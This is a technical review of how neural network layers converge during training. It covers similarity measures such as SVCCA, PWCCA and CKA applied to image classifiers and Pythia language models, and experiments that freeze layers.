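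Counting positions as inputs works only if both layers have the same grid, since the rows of the two matrices have to correspond. A layer keeps the same grid throughout training, so convergence curves can use this method. For layers with different grids, the tutorial suggests either averaging each filter's activations over all positions or interpolating the smaller grid to the size of the larger one. Morcos and colleagues averaged when comparing image classifiers. Averaging leaves one row per image and one column per filter, but discards all information about where in the image a filter responded.

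When Raghu and colleagues counted every position as a neuron, they used a Fourier transform to make the calculation manageable. The transform splits one very large covariance matrix into many small blocks, one for each spatial frequency. The split is exact only if the dataset includes every shifted copy of every image, but it is approximately right for ordinary photographs. The tutorial describes the other methods as simpler.

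Treating positions as neurons also discards the layout of the image. Williams and colleagues point out that a measure unaffected by the order of neurons is then also unaffected by scrambling the pixels the same way in every image. They proposed a version of the Procrustes distance that keeps the grid intact and allows only shifts of the whole image and rotations among the filters. In their 2021 tests on CIFAR-10, this distance levelled off as they added images, while the version with positions as neurons was still rising when they had used all 10,000 test images.

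## Convergence of layers observed in image networks

The idea that lower layers settle first is older than the scores researchers now use to measure it. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, based it on pictures of what individual filters respond to. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network for 70 epochs on ImageNet, which contained 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For a random selection of filters, they found the training image that activated each one most strongly and traced the activation back through the network to the pixels that caused it. In the trained network, second-layer filters responded to corners and edges, third-layer filters to textures such as mesh, and fifth-layer filters to whole objects such as keyboards.

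They made these pictures at eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64. The pictures for the lower layers stopped changing within a few epochs, while those for the upper layers took 40 to 50 epochs to develop.

Each picture depends on a single image, though, so it changes abruptly when a different image becomes the one that activates the filter most strongly, even if the filter has hardly changed. This probably exaggerates change in the upper layers, where images that look quite different can activate the same filter. The timing of convergence also depends on the training schedule, because Zeiler and Fergus reduced the learning rate (the size of each training step) by hand whenever the error on held-out images stopped falling.

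*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) studied AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. It relied less on single images because it averaged each neuron's response over all the images in a class. The average responses of the early layers settled in the first two epochs and then changed less and less. Deeper layers settled later, and by the end only the last layers were still changing much. The network's mistakes changed in a matching order. After one epoch it could already separate natural objects from artefacts, and it separated narrower groups of classes later. Simple classifiers trained on the early layers' activations could also separate the broad groups almost as well as the full network.

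### SVCCA on CIFAR-10

Neither of these studies put a number on how close a layer was to its final state. Raghu and colleagues did so in 2017 with SVCCA, for two networks trained on CIFAR-10:

- The convolutional network had four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, in which every neuron reads every neuron of the layer below. Pooling and batch normalisation layers came in between. (Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's activations to a standard mean and variance.)
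- The residual network had three groups of ten blocks. Residual networks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output.

Earlier methods of comparing layers required training an extra network for each comparison, but SVCCA needed little enough computation to use at every recorded step. Raghu and colleagues arranged the scores for each step in a grid, with the layers at that step along one axis and the fully trained layers along the other. The scores on the diagonal show how similar each layer is to its own final state. They also plotted these diagonal scores over time, which gives one convergence curve per layer.

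In both networks, layers closer to the input approached their final representations earlier. Raghu and colleagues described the pattern as broadly bottom-up and judged it from the plots, without setting a threshold for convergence.

They noted one exception at the very top of the network but did not explain it. A plausible reason is that the labels largely determine what the top layers must produce. When Raghu and colleagues compared two fully trained networks that started from different seeds, the first and last layers were similar and the middle layers less so. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that the final outputs of separately trained networks were nearly identical on the training images, even for networks that had memorised shuffled labels. A layer this tightly constrained could get close to its final state as soon as the network starts classifying well, even if the layers below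 are still changing.

In the grids, batch normalisation layers were almost perfectly similar to the layers just before them, as expected, because CCA ignores rescaling. The similarity was not quite perfect because normalisation changes which directions make up the top 99 percent of the variance. The residual network's grid also had stripes, because the skip connections made layers similar to earlier ones.

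The stripes affect how strongly the results support bottom-up convergence. If a block's output includes a copy of its input, part of that output settles as soon as the block below does. The convergence curves of neighbouring blocks are therefore not independent, so thirty blocks converging in order is weaker evidence than thirty independent observations would be.

### Directions that settle and directions that drift

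Morcos and colleagues found that many canonical correlations keep changing after performance levels off. Part of their evidence came from a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. It had eleven convolutional layers, with 64 filters in each of the first two and 512 in each of the last three. A plain average of the correlations would have kept rising long after the network stopped improving at its task.

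The unconverged directions might have been useful features that were slow to form. To investigate, Morcos and colleagues followed particular directions through training:

1. They ran CCA between a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through.
2. They kept the 100 early directions that correlated best with the halfway state, and the 100 that correlated worst.
3. They compared each set with the layer at other times during training.

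The best 100 stayed closely correlated with the layer throughout, while the worst 100 quickly became uncorrelated with it. The two sets were chosen by their correlation at the halfway point, so they were guaranteed to differ there, and only the differences at other checkpoints are evidence.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that the network had learned what it needed for the task by about halfway through training. They treated the drifting directions as noise mainly because performance stayed level while those directions changed. But performance would also stay level if the directions carried useful information and the layers above kept adjusting to their drift. They did not delete the drifting directions to see whether accuracy fell. Raghu and colleagues found that a layer of 512 neurons could do nearly as well with 25 directions, which makes the noise explanation more likely, though they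 selected those 25 differently.

Drifting directions could also create some of the bottom-up pattern. The top layers of this network have eight times as many filters as the bottom ones. If a wider layer has a larger share of directions it doesn't need, an unweighted average will make it look slower to converge, even if its useful directions settle just as early. The experiment can't rule this out because it needs two separate sets of 100 directions from each layer, and only the upper six layers have at least 200 filters. PWCCA should reduce the problem by giving small directions less weight, but Morcos and colleagues used it to draw convergence curves only for recurrent language models.

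### When test error falls a second time

Networks can keep changing long after they classify every training image correctly. In *How Does Perfect Fitting Affect Representation Learning?*, an earlier version of their study of architectures and optimizers, Sharon and Dar (2024) tracked this later period with CKA heat maps covering 4,000 epochs. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 at a small, constant learning rate. All the labels were correct in one run, and 20 percent were wrong in another.

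With correct labels, the network first fitted all its training data at around epoch 1,000, and its test error never rose and then fell again. With wrong labels, the test error went through epoch-wise double descent, in which it fell, rose to a peak at about the time the network first fitted all the data, including the wrong labels, and then fell again.

Sharon and Dar made heat maps for the first layer, the four main groups of layers (ResNet blocks) and the final fully connected layer, using 2,048 test images. The deeper layers changed much more in the run with double descent. In the fourth block and the final layer, even nearby epochs had noticeably lower CKA scores than in the run with correct labels. The lower blocks had long stable periods that seemed unaffected when the network reached a perfect fit. Near the end of training, the final layer briefly became very unlike its state at any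 earlier time.

This fits the bottom-up rule in one respect, because the deeper layers were again the last to stop changing. However, a convergence curve for the final layer would depend heavily on when training stopped, because the layer reached its last state only near the end.

As a second test, Sharon and Dar compared pairs of linear probes of the same layer from different epochs. They measured how often the two probes made the same prediction on a grid of 2,500 points on each of 500 planes in image space, each passing through three training images. Agreement was again lower in the deep layers when double descent occurred. Only the probe on the deep fourth block showed a clear double descent in its test error.

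CKA and the probes work very differently, so their agreement is good evidence that the deeper layers did change more. The cause is less clear, because Sharon and Dar compared the heat maps by eye and the two runs differed in both their labels and the shape of their test error curves. Memorising wrong labels might have caused the extra change whether or not the test error fell a second time.

### Vision transformers at the point of perfect fit

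Sharon and Dar also trained ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. ViT-B/16 passes the sequence through twelve transformer blocks.

Its heat maps showed a change at around epoch 1,000, when the network first fitted all its training data. Representations from before that point were similar to one another, as were those from after it, but the two groups differed. The change appeared in all the transformer blocks, most clearly in the deep ones, both with and without wrong labels.

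An event late in training changed blocks at every depth at about the same time. Under a strict bottom-up rule, the lower blocks would have finished well before then, and only the upper ones would still have been changing. The timing is approximate because Sharon and Dar compared only every tenth epoch at that stage, so a change that moved up through the blocks within ten epochs would look simultaneous. The lower blocks may also have settled first early in training and then changed again, so the bottom-up rule could hold for the first part of a run but not for the whole run.

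The later version of the study found that the stages of training were easier to tell apart in vision transformers than in ResNets, and with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. How a layer changes during training therefore depends on the architecture and optimizer as well as the layer's depth.

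### A first layer that returns towards its random start

Sharon and Dar found that the CKA scores of ResNet-18's first layer were high throughout training, even when they compared the layer with its untrained state. Late in training, its similarity to that random start was close to 1. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues had found a similarity slightly above 0.8 for the first layer of a ten-layer convolutional network. A convergence curve for such a layer is high from step zero, before the layer has learned anything, which makes the first layer of ResNet-18 seem to be the clearest case of early convergence.

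The layer's representation moved away from its random initialization during the epochs when test error was low, then moved back once the network fitted all its training data. The layer that looks the most settled was therefore reversing an earlier change. On a curve of similarity to the last checkpoint, this reversal would appear only as a small dip in a line that is high throughout.

With 20 percent of labels wrong, the return occurred at the standard width of 64 filters in the first block and largely also at 52, but not at 42 or 32. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the standard network behave more like a narrower one. The return disappeared when Sharon and Dar effectively turned off Adam's scaling of the updates by raising a small constant in Adam from $10^{-8}$ to 0.01.

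The probes partly disagreed with CKA. Like CKA, they showed the first layer becoming more like its random start, but by the end of training it was different again. The probes' scores also varied over a wider range, which suggests that they picked up changes that CKA barely detected.

This bears on a dispute about whether first layers learn much. In *What do CNNs learn in the first layer and why?* (2023), Chowers and Weiss reported that training gives first-layer filters a characteristic profile, consistent across architectures and very different from a random one. Sharon and Dar argue that this is not true in general, and that the earlier result probably reflects shorter training. In one example, training ended after 200 epochs, at about the time of perfect fit. The two studies also measured different things. Chowers and Weiss analysed the filters, while Sharon and Dar used CKA, which compares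 activations and depends mostly on their highest-variance directions. A first layer may largely inherit those directions from the photographs, so its filters could change a good deal and still produce a CKA score near 1.

### Separately trained networks align within one epoch

Researchers also use "convergence" to mean that networks trained from different seeds come to resemble each other. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues measured this with PWCCA distance, which is 1 minus the PWCCA score, in groups of five networks whose widths ranged from a quarter to seven times the standard. Before training, the distance between networks was about 0.67 for the narrowest and 0.63 for the widest. After training, it was about 0.47 for the narrowest and 0.28 for the widest. Training had made the networks more alike, especially the wide ones, but comparing the start with the end doesn't show when this happened.

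Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, studied when layers converge during training. They trained pairs of networks from different seeds in four architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and VGG-16 and VGG-19, which are convolutional networks without skip connections. Training lasted 100 epochs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and 80 epochs on ImageNet. To keep the calculation manageable, they used each filter's activation only at the centre of the image. They reported the correlation between the two networks' layers after the best Procrustes rotation.

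The researchers saved the weights after every epoch and compared the networks over the first ten. Most of the increase in alignment happened in the first epoch, well before accuracy peaked. The paper's abstract says "nearly all" of the eventual alignment happened by then, while its results section says "the majority". The earliest convolutional layers, however, were well aligned even before training, because an untrained early layer computes something close to a linear function of the image. Training sometimes made these layers slightly less alike.

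Two networks might stay aligned only because they are passing through the same stages at the same time. Kapoor and colleagues therefore compared the early checkpoints with fully trained networks. Alignment again rose sharply in the first epoch and then levelled off. The same happened between two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet without labels.

One result from vision transformers fits the bottom-up rule poorly. Kapoor and colleagues trained them for 25 epochs and compared the token that each network uses to collect information for classification. After the first epoch, alignment between networks increased consistently only in the input embedding, the lowest stage of the network. Because the comparison is between networks, it doesn't directly contradict Raghu and colleagues' curves, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if lower layers always finished first.

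Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know when in the first epoch the networks align, so the layers could still align from the bottom up during that epoch. They cite a 2020 study by Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, which found that most of the reorganisation of representations happens within the first few hundred training steps.

They attribute the early alignment mainly to the statistics of the images, the architecture and early training dynamics, rather than to the networks reaching the same solution to the task. The wording is more cautious in Kapoor and colleagues' short conference paper, where the early timing "suggests" this explanation. The network trained without labels aligned on the same schedule, which supports the explanation. But timing alone is weak evidence, because networks also start learning the task in the first epoch. AlexNet could already separate natural objects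 from artefacts by then.

### Alignment between networks and change within them

If networks align within one epoch, it may seem odd that Zeiler and Fergus saw upper-layer features still developing after 40. The two findings are compatible, because two networks can keep changing without becoming any more or less alike. In this invented example, $u_1$ to $u_5$ are uncorrelated patterns of activation across the inputs, and each network has two neurons:

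| Network | After epoch 1 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| A | $3u_1$, $u_2$ | $3u_1$, $u_3$ |
| B | $3u_1$, $u_4$ | $3u_1$, $u_5$ |

The networks share only $u_1$. Mean CCA between A and B is 0.5 whichever checkpoints we compare, so their alignment is complete after one epoch. But each network later replaces its weaker pattern, so mean CCA between A and its own final state is 0.5 after epoch 1 and must rise to 1 by the end. A flat alignment curve shows that the networks have stopped gaining common structure, but each may still be learning structure of its own.

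A curve can also be flat because the measure misses the change. Kapoor and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result, noting that some alignment measures miss subtle changes that matter for the task. They found that allowing any linear map between two fully trained networks aligned them only slightly better than allowing rotations alone. The choice between those two kinds of measure is therefore less likely to affect the result much, but neither captures how the structure is divided among individual neurons.

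In convolutional networks, that division is partly shared between seeds. For VGG-19 on ImageNet, matching neurons one to one gave correlations of 0.29 to 0.80, depending on the layer. Randomly rotating one network's axes lowered the range to 0.17 to 0.56. Vision transformers showed no such drop. The curves over training used only the rotation-based score, so they can't show whether individual neurons in convolutional networks start to match across seeds in the first epoch or later.

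The measured similarity between layers also depends on the input images. Kapoor and colleagues tested fully trained ImageNet networks on 17 sets of altered or unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. Early layers of separately trained networks stayed about as closely aligned as on ordinary photographs, while later layers were less aligned. Raghu and colleagues computed their curves only on CIFAR-10 images. An upper layer that seems to have settled on those images could still be changing its responses to less familiar ones, and the gap between lower and upper layers could be wider than the curves show.

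With these limits, convergence curves can show the order in which layers approach their final representations, but not whether the remaining changes are important to the network. A layer with a score of 0.95 might need no more training, or the last 0.05 might include something that later layers depend on. Raghu and colleagues assumed that the remaining changes in lower layers were unnecessary when they proposed Freeze Training, which stops updating those layers partway through a run.

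## Convergence of layers observed in language models

### Recurrent networks

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether recurrent language models converge from the bottom up, as image classifiers do. They trained LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, to predict the next word in two text datasets, Penn Treebank and the larger WikiText-2.

Under PWCCA, the lower layers of the shallow networks reached their final representations first on both datasets. A deeper network trained on WikiText-2 showed a similar pattern. Morcos and colleagues also plotted the unweighted mean of the canonical correlations for the deeper network, and the results changed noticeably. They concluded that the weighted version was more accurate because cosine and Euclidean distance, which don't use canonical correlations, also showed the lower layers converging first, though with more noise.

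The matching results from PWCCA, cosine distance and Euclidean distance are weaker support for bottom-up convergence than they look, because all three measures depend mostly on the directions with the largest activations. The unweighted mean, the only one of the four measures that counts weak directions as much as strong ones, gave a different result. The results are good evidence that the strong directions in these networks settled from the bottom up, but the weak directions may have settled in a different order.

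### Comparing a language model with taggers

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found an exception to the bottom-up order. They trained a two-layer LSTM for 50 epochs on 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia and, after every epoch, compared each layer with its final state. The first layer converged slightly after the second. They suggested that their much larger training set might explain the difference from earlier results.

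There are other possible explanations. SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction it keeps, so it is closer to the unweighted mean than to PWCCA. The second layer was also the top one, and Raghu and colleagues had already noted an exception at the top of their image networks. The network updated its weights about 160,000 times per epoch, so if the first layer settled before the second during the initial epoch and then drifted, these measurements would not have shown it.

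The main aim of the study was to find out what kinds of information the network learned first. Saphra and Lopez trained separate networks, called taggers, to predict a label for the next word instead of the word itself. The labels covered three kinds of information:

- **Part of speech**, such as noun or verb, in a coarse version with 17 classes and a fine version with 36.
- **Meaning**, such as whether a word refers to an entity or an event, with 14 coarse or 67 fine classes.
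- **Topic**, which was simply the Wikipedia article the word came from, out of 100 articles.

After each epoch, each layer of the language model was compared with the corresponding layer of each fully trained tagger using SVCCA. A high score suggests that the language model represents its inputs much as the tagger does. As a reference for high scores, two language models trained from different seeds scored only about 0.64 when compared with each other. Taggers trained on shuffled labels provided a reference for low scores, but they still scored above zero, probably because all the networks read the same text.

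In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the coarse part-of-speech tagger, and this similarity appeared early in training. The meaning taggers scored lower. The topic tagger scored lowest and took longest to stabilise. Its score rose during training but stayed below that of the tagger trained on shuffled topics. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the network at first discards the long-range context it needs to identify a topic and later learns to keep more of it.

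The comparison between part of speech and topic is the most reliable, because both taggers learned from the same Wikipedia articles. The meaning taggers learned from a different corpus, which lowered their scores somewhat. The ranking also changed when the taggers labelled the word they had just read instead of the next one. The fine part-of-speech tagger became the most similar to the language model, and the coarse tagger's similarity dropped sharply.

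Saphra and Lopez also trained probes on the same layers. The probes' accuracy hardly changed during training, even though the language model improved and its SVCCA scores changed. They concluded that probes are ineffective for studying learning dynamics. However, many words have only one usual part of speech, so a probe can do well by memorising which word goes with which label. The probes may also have reached their final accuracy before the end of the first epoch. *PolyPythias*, a later study with earlier checkpoints, found that probe scores on linguistic tasks rose above the random baseline at around step 1,000 and were close to their final values by step 10,000.

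Language models can learn some structures in parallel. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages whose grammars contain smaller grammars, much as a sentence contains phrases. They proved that the model's error is a sum of separate errors, one for each smaller grammar. The transformers reduced all these errors in parallel instead of learning the simple grammars first. An earlier study by Cagnetta and Wyart found distinct stages, but its grammars had no recursion and its models predicted only the final token.

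### Pythia models of five sizes

In the most detailed study of layer convergence in transformers, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024) used five Pythia models, with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They examined every available checkpoint up to step 1,000, then step 3,000 and every 10,000 steps after that. At each checkpoint, they ran the last batch of training data through the model and used linear CKA to compare its activations with those of the final checkpoint.

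Each transformer layer has two main components. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream:

$$x' = x_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(x_{\ell-1}), \qquad x_\ell = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared the added outputs, $\text{Attention}(x_{\ell-1})$ and $\text{MLP}(x')$, instead of the running total $x_\ell$. The two choices can give very different scores. Suppose the running total already contains the strong pattern $3u_1$ from the layers below, and a layer adds the weak pattern $u_2$ early in training but $u_3$ at the end. The CKA score of the layer's added output is 0 because the layer has replaced its whole contribution. The score of the running total is 0.99 because it contains $3u_1$ both times. Curves for the running total can therefore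 make an upper layer look settled because they include the output of the layers below. Curves for the added outputs exclude it, although a layer's added output still depends on the input it receives from below.

By 20 percent of training, the average score across layers had reached about 0.8 for the MLPs and 0.7 for attention in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, compared with around 0.5 in the two smallest models. The larger models approached their final states more steadily. In every model, earlier layers converged sooner than later ones. The larger models had higher averages because more of their later layers converged early, while many layers in the small models reached their final state only towards the end of training.

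The paper describes nearly all layers of the larger models as stable within the first 20 percent of training, which is a generous reading of these scores. If a layer's variance were spread evenly over ten directions, a CKA score of 0.8 would mean that two of the ten had yet to be replaced. The timing is also coarse, with no measurements between steps 3,000 and 13,000, when much of the change in other Pythia studies takes place.

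The runs differed in learning rate as well as model size. The smallest model had a peak learning rate of 0.001, about six times that of the largest. Larger steps could keep a layer changing for longer, so the slower convergence of the small models may partly reflect their learning rates. The learning rate also fell gradually during every run. As the steps shrink, each checkpoint becomes more like the next, which pushes all the curves towards 1 near the end whether or not the layers have finished learning.

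### Effective rank

Diehl Martinez and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights that write each component's output to the residual stream. They measured the effective rank of these weight matrices, which is roughly the number of directions a matrix uses to a substantial degree. If $\sigma_k$ are the matrix's singular values and $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$ is each one's share of the total, then

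$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

A matrix with two equal singular values has an effective rank of 2. This falls to about 1.75 if the values are 3 and 1, and to 1 if one is zero. To compare models of different widths, Diehl Martinez and colleagues divided the effective rank by the number of available dimensions. This proportion was slightly higher in the larger models, where it stabilised early. In the smaller models it kept falling throughout training, especially in the later layers. The gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, also generally covered a larger share of the available directions in the larger models.

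They then asked whether the layers that converged early were the same layers that had a high effective rank. A layer counted as early if its CKA score reached 0.45 within the first 10 percent of training. Its weights counted as high-rank if their proportional effective rank was at least 0.95 at the end, and its gradients if theirs was at least 90 percent of the highest value in any layer. The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how well two such yes-or-no classifications agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation:

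| Model | Layers | Attention weights | Attention gradients | MLP weights | MLP gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 160M | 12 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| 410M | 24 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The agreement is strong for attention and much weaker for the MLP weights. Diehl Martinez and colleagues suggest this is because the effective rank of the MLP weights stays high throughout training in all but the smallest model, leaving little variation to correlate.

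The perfect scores for the 70-million-parameter model are limited evidence because it has only six layers. If three of the six met each criterion, the two sets would match by chance one time in 20. Depth alone could also produce the correlation, if early layers tend both to converge sooner and to have a higher rank, even if neither property affects the other. Diehl Martinez and colleagues say that the relationship is purely correlational and propose testing whether raising a layer's effective rank makes it converge faster.

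### Later studies of the same models

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* studied Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters and found that only the first two layers levelled off before the end of training. Its method builds a dictionary for each layer from the activations of particular words in particular texts. The similarity of two layers is the number of entries their dictionaries share, divided by the number of distinct entries across both.

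The measure did well on a separate test of matching corresponding layers in GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For the small version of GPT-2, it was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for CKA and 50 percent for SVCCA. Its results on Pythia are broadly consistent with those of Diehl Martinez and colleagues, who also found slow convergence in small models. The retest did not include the 1.4- and 2.8-billion-parameter models, for which the claim of early convergence is strongest.

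Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, reported much earlier convergence in one of those larger models, Pythia-1.4B. They compared its residual stream with that of Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a different way of carrying information along the text. By step 5,000, about 4 percent of the way through training, the Pythia checkpoint was already as similar to Mamba as it was to its own final state. They call this rapid convergence, but, as with the image networks that aligned within one epoch, an early match with another network does not show that the layers had stopped changing.

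Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also used a different measure. They whitened the activations before computing CKA because a single direction dominates the variance in Pythia. When the whitening and the comparison use the same tokens and the layers have the same width, the score equals the mean squared canonical correlation, so it behaves like CCA. With about 10,000 tokens and 2,048 neurons, two unrelated random layers would score about 0.2.

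A second method, which does not use whitening, also supported the early date. For each of 10,000 tokens, it identified the ten tokens with the most similar activations in each model and counted how many the two models had in common. This overlap was also high by step 5,000, but the share of variance in the largest principal component did not settle until about 25 percent of training. Small neighbourhoods of similar tokens can evidently form well before the overall shape of the representation settles.

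Other studies have compared layers more directly, with mixed results for the bottom-up order. *Layer by Layer* (2025) measured several properties of Pythia's layers, including how much each layer compresses its input and how sharply the activations turn from one token to the next. The earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase of training, while the middle layers changed most. The stability of the earliest layers fits the idea that they mainly turn tokens into a basic representation and then change little. However, a simple progression from bottom to top would not produce more change in the middle layers than in the late ones.

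*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tracked how evenly variance was spread across directions in Pythia and OLMo-2, a family of open models from the research institute AI2. The spread went through the same three phases at all depths. This result is compatible with bottom-up convergence under CKA, because two layers can have the same spread of variance while representing different things. However, at least one large change in the representations happens throughout the network without the lower layers having to converge first.

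The lowest stage of a language model is its table of input embeddings, which gives each token its starting vector. If layers converged strictly from the bottom up, this table would settle first. But Saphra and Lopez found in 2018 that their model's embeddings kept growing less similar to those of the taggers as training went on. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) similarly found that, in modern models, the embeddings' correlations with many linguistic features peaked very early, but the embeddings kept changing long afterwards. Between steps 20,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's training, the words that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals.

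A convergence curve would probably not show large changes in the embeddings of rare words. These words fill very few rows of a matrix built from ordinary text, so the changes hardly affect the CKA score. The curve could be nearly flat while the model was still learning how thousands of uncommon words relate to one another.

Layers also become more distinct as training proceeds. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to compare the layers within each checkpoint. Many pairs of layers were similar at early checkpoints, but later the layers formed clearer groups. These groups were clearest in a model that had trained on formal logic before language. Even at the end of language training, its middle layers differed from those of a model that had skipped the logic. The final state that a convergence curve uses as its reference therefore depends partly on what the network learned first.

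### When a model can use what its layers represent

A layer can contain information that later layers do not use. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, tested this by changing activations inside seven models at eight checkpoints each, including Pythia and OLMo models:

1. They split a layer's activations into a set of component directions.
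2. They chose weights that kept some components and suppressed others.
3. They put the reduced activations back into the model and measured how much its predictions changed.

Selecting the components that best reconstructed the activations required keeping a median of 73 percent of the available set. Only 6.6 percent were needed when components were selected to best preserve the model's predictions, with accuracy falling by 0.8 percentage points. These smaller sets reconstructed the activations very poorly, with a squared error of about 96 percent of the layer's variance, hardly better than replacing every activation with the average one.

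Most of the variation in these layers therefore had little effect on the predictions tested. Bernas and colleagues explain this with an approximation for small changes. If $R$ is the squared error in the activations and $\bar\lambda$ is how sensitive the rest of the network is to errors in those particular directions, the change in the predictions is about

$$\tfrac12\,\bar\lambda R$$

The effect of an error in a layer's representation depends on how strongly later layers respond to the direction of that error, so a small error can do more harm than a large one. CKA weights directions by their variance but not by this sensitivity. A CKA curve may therefore still be rising because of changes that barely affect the predictions, or be almost flat while a small but important part of the representation is changing.

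In the Pythia models, the reduced activations disturbed predictions more at later checkpoints, at every sampled layer and with almost no relation to depth. The OLMo model showed the same trend over time, but with larger effects in its later layers. EuroBERT-210M, a model trained to fill in missing words, showed the opposite trend over time. These results do not show when a layer becomes useful, because Bernas and colleagues did not set a threshold for sufficiency or look for the first checkpoint to pass it. They also tested only one predicted token per text. Their results therefore do not contradict the CKA order, but they give no evidence of a matching order in how Pythia uses its layers.

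*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports a clearer difference in timing. It studied how OLMo-2-7B answers questions about people mentioned earlier in a text, using ten checkpoints from 5 billion training tokens onwards. Early in training, the model's internal representation of a question switched from being organised by the person's name to being organised by the order in which the text mentioned the people. To test whether the model used this order, the researchers edited the activations to point to a different position and checked whether the answer changed to match. The representations were organised by order before the model could use that order to answer. The distribution of this structure across layers settled last and kept shifting throughout training.

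In this case the representation formed before it was used, but in other cases performance levels off while the representation continues to change. In PolyPythias, probe scores made most of their improvement by step 10,000, but the directions carrying the information became more stable only afterwards. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) matched individual features across checkpoints of Pythia-1B and estimated how much each one affected the model's answers on grammatical tasks. Even after accuracy had stopped improving, more general features, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs, replaced some features that responded to particular words.

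The effect of model size also looks different when measured from the model's outputs. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured how much Pythia's predicted probabilities changed between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. After step 10,000, the change stayed within a narrow range that was about the same for all model sizes. The CKA curves, by contrast, showed small models converging much more slowly than large ones. These results can both be true, because the first measures how fast the predictions change, while CKA measures how far the hidden layers still are from their final state. But even though small models' layers converged slowly, their predictions were not necessarily changing unusually fast.

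Similarity between networks can also rise while their outputs move apart. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared the predictions of Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions became sharply less alike, even though every model was getting better at predicting text. During this period, the models began to use context instead of relying mainly on word frequency. The smallest models' predictions never became much more alike again. The early match that Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found at step 5,000 therefore does not show that the models had settled on the same predictions.

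The mismatch between a network's similarity scores and its behaviour can be greatest after the main training run. In *PRISM* (2026), reinforcement learning, a stage meant to improve a model's answers, left CKA scores above 0.998 in every layer. Researchers have to intervene in training and observe the effect on the network to find out whether a layer with a high score has finished learning.

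## Experiments that freeze, reset or swap layers

Freezing a layer is a direct way to test whether it has finished learning. The researcher stops updating its weights, lets the rest of the network continue training, and compares the final accuracy with that of a run where no layer is frozen. If the layer had finished learning, the two accuracies should be about the same.

Freezing a layer isn't a decisive test of whether it has converged, because the layers still training can adjust to it and make up for whatever it failed to learn. Resetting a layer to its weights from an earlier checkpoint, or swapping in a layer from another network, is a stricter test if the network isn't retrained afterwards.

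### Freezing on a fixed schedule

Freeze Training, which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, freezes layers one at a time from the bottom up. In a network of $L$ layers, layer $\ell$ stops learning after a fraction $\ell/L$ of training, so the first of ten layers learns for 10 percent of the run and the fifth for half of it. In their residual network, they froze whole blocks on a similar schedule. They averaged the results over ten runs on CIFAR-10 and reported that Freeze Training reduced the computation needed for training and improved accuracy on new images.

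Freeze Training saves computation only in the backward pass, when training works down from the output to find out how each weight should change. A frozen layer still takes part in the forward pass, which computes activations from the bottom up, because the layers above need its output. *FreezeOut* (Brock, Lim and colleagues, 2017) estimated savings by assuming that the two passes take the same amount of computation. On that assumption, Freeze Training would save a little over a fifth of the computation in a network of ten layers that each need the same amount.

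The gain in accuracy makes the result harder to interpret. If the lower layers had finished learning, freezing them would have made no difference. The improvement suggests that they would have kept changing in ways that made the network worse on new images. Raghu and colleagues compared the effect to early stopping, which ends training before a network overfits, or fits the quirks of its training data. Freezing may therefore work as regularisation, which limits overfitting. Their result suggests that the later updates to the lower layers were unnecessary, but not that those layers had converged.

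The experiment also does not test the order in which layers converge, because its schedule freezes the lower layers first regardless of their SVCCA scores. A better test would compare this schedule with one that freezes layers from the top down for the same share of training.

FreezeOut, which appeared in the same year, lowers each layer's learning rate gradually to zero, starting with the first layer. Its results depended on the architecture:

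- **Wide residual networks**, which have more filters per layer than standard ones, trained about 20 percent faster with no loss of accuracy.
- **DenseNets**, in which each layer reads the outputs of many earlier layers, also trained up to 20 percent faster but became less accurate. The abstract gives the cost as a 3 percent loss in accuracy, while the main text describes a *relative* increase in test error of at most 3 percent, which is much smaller.
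- **VGG networks**, which have no skip connections, did not benefit.

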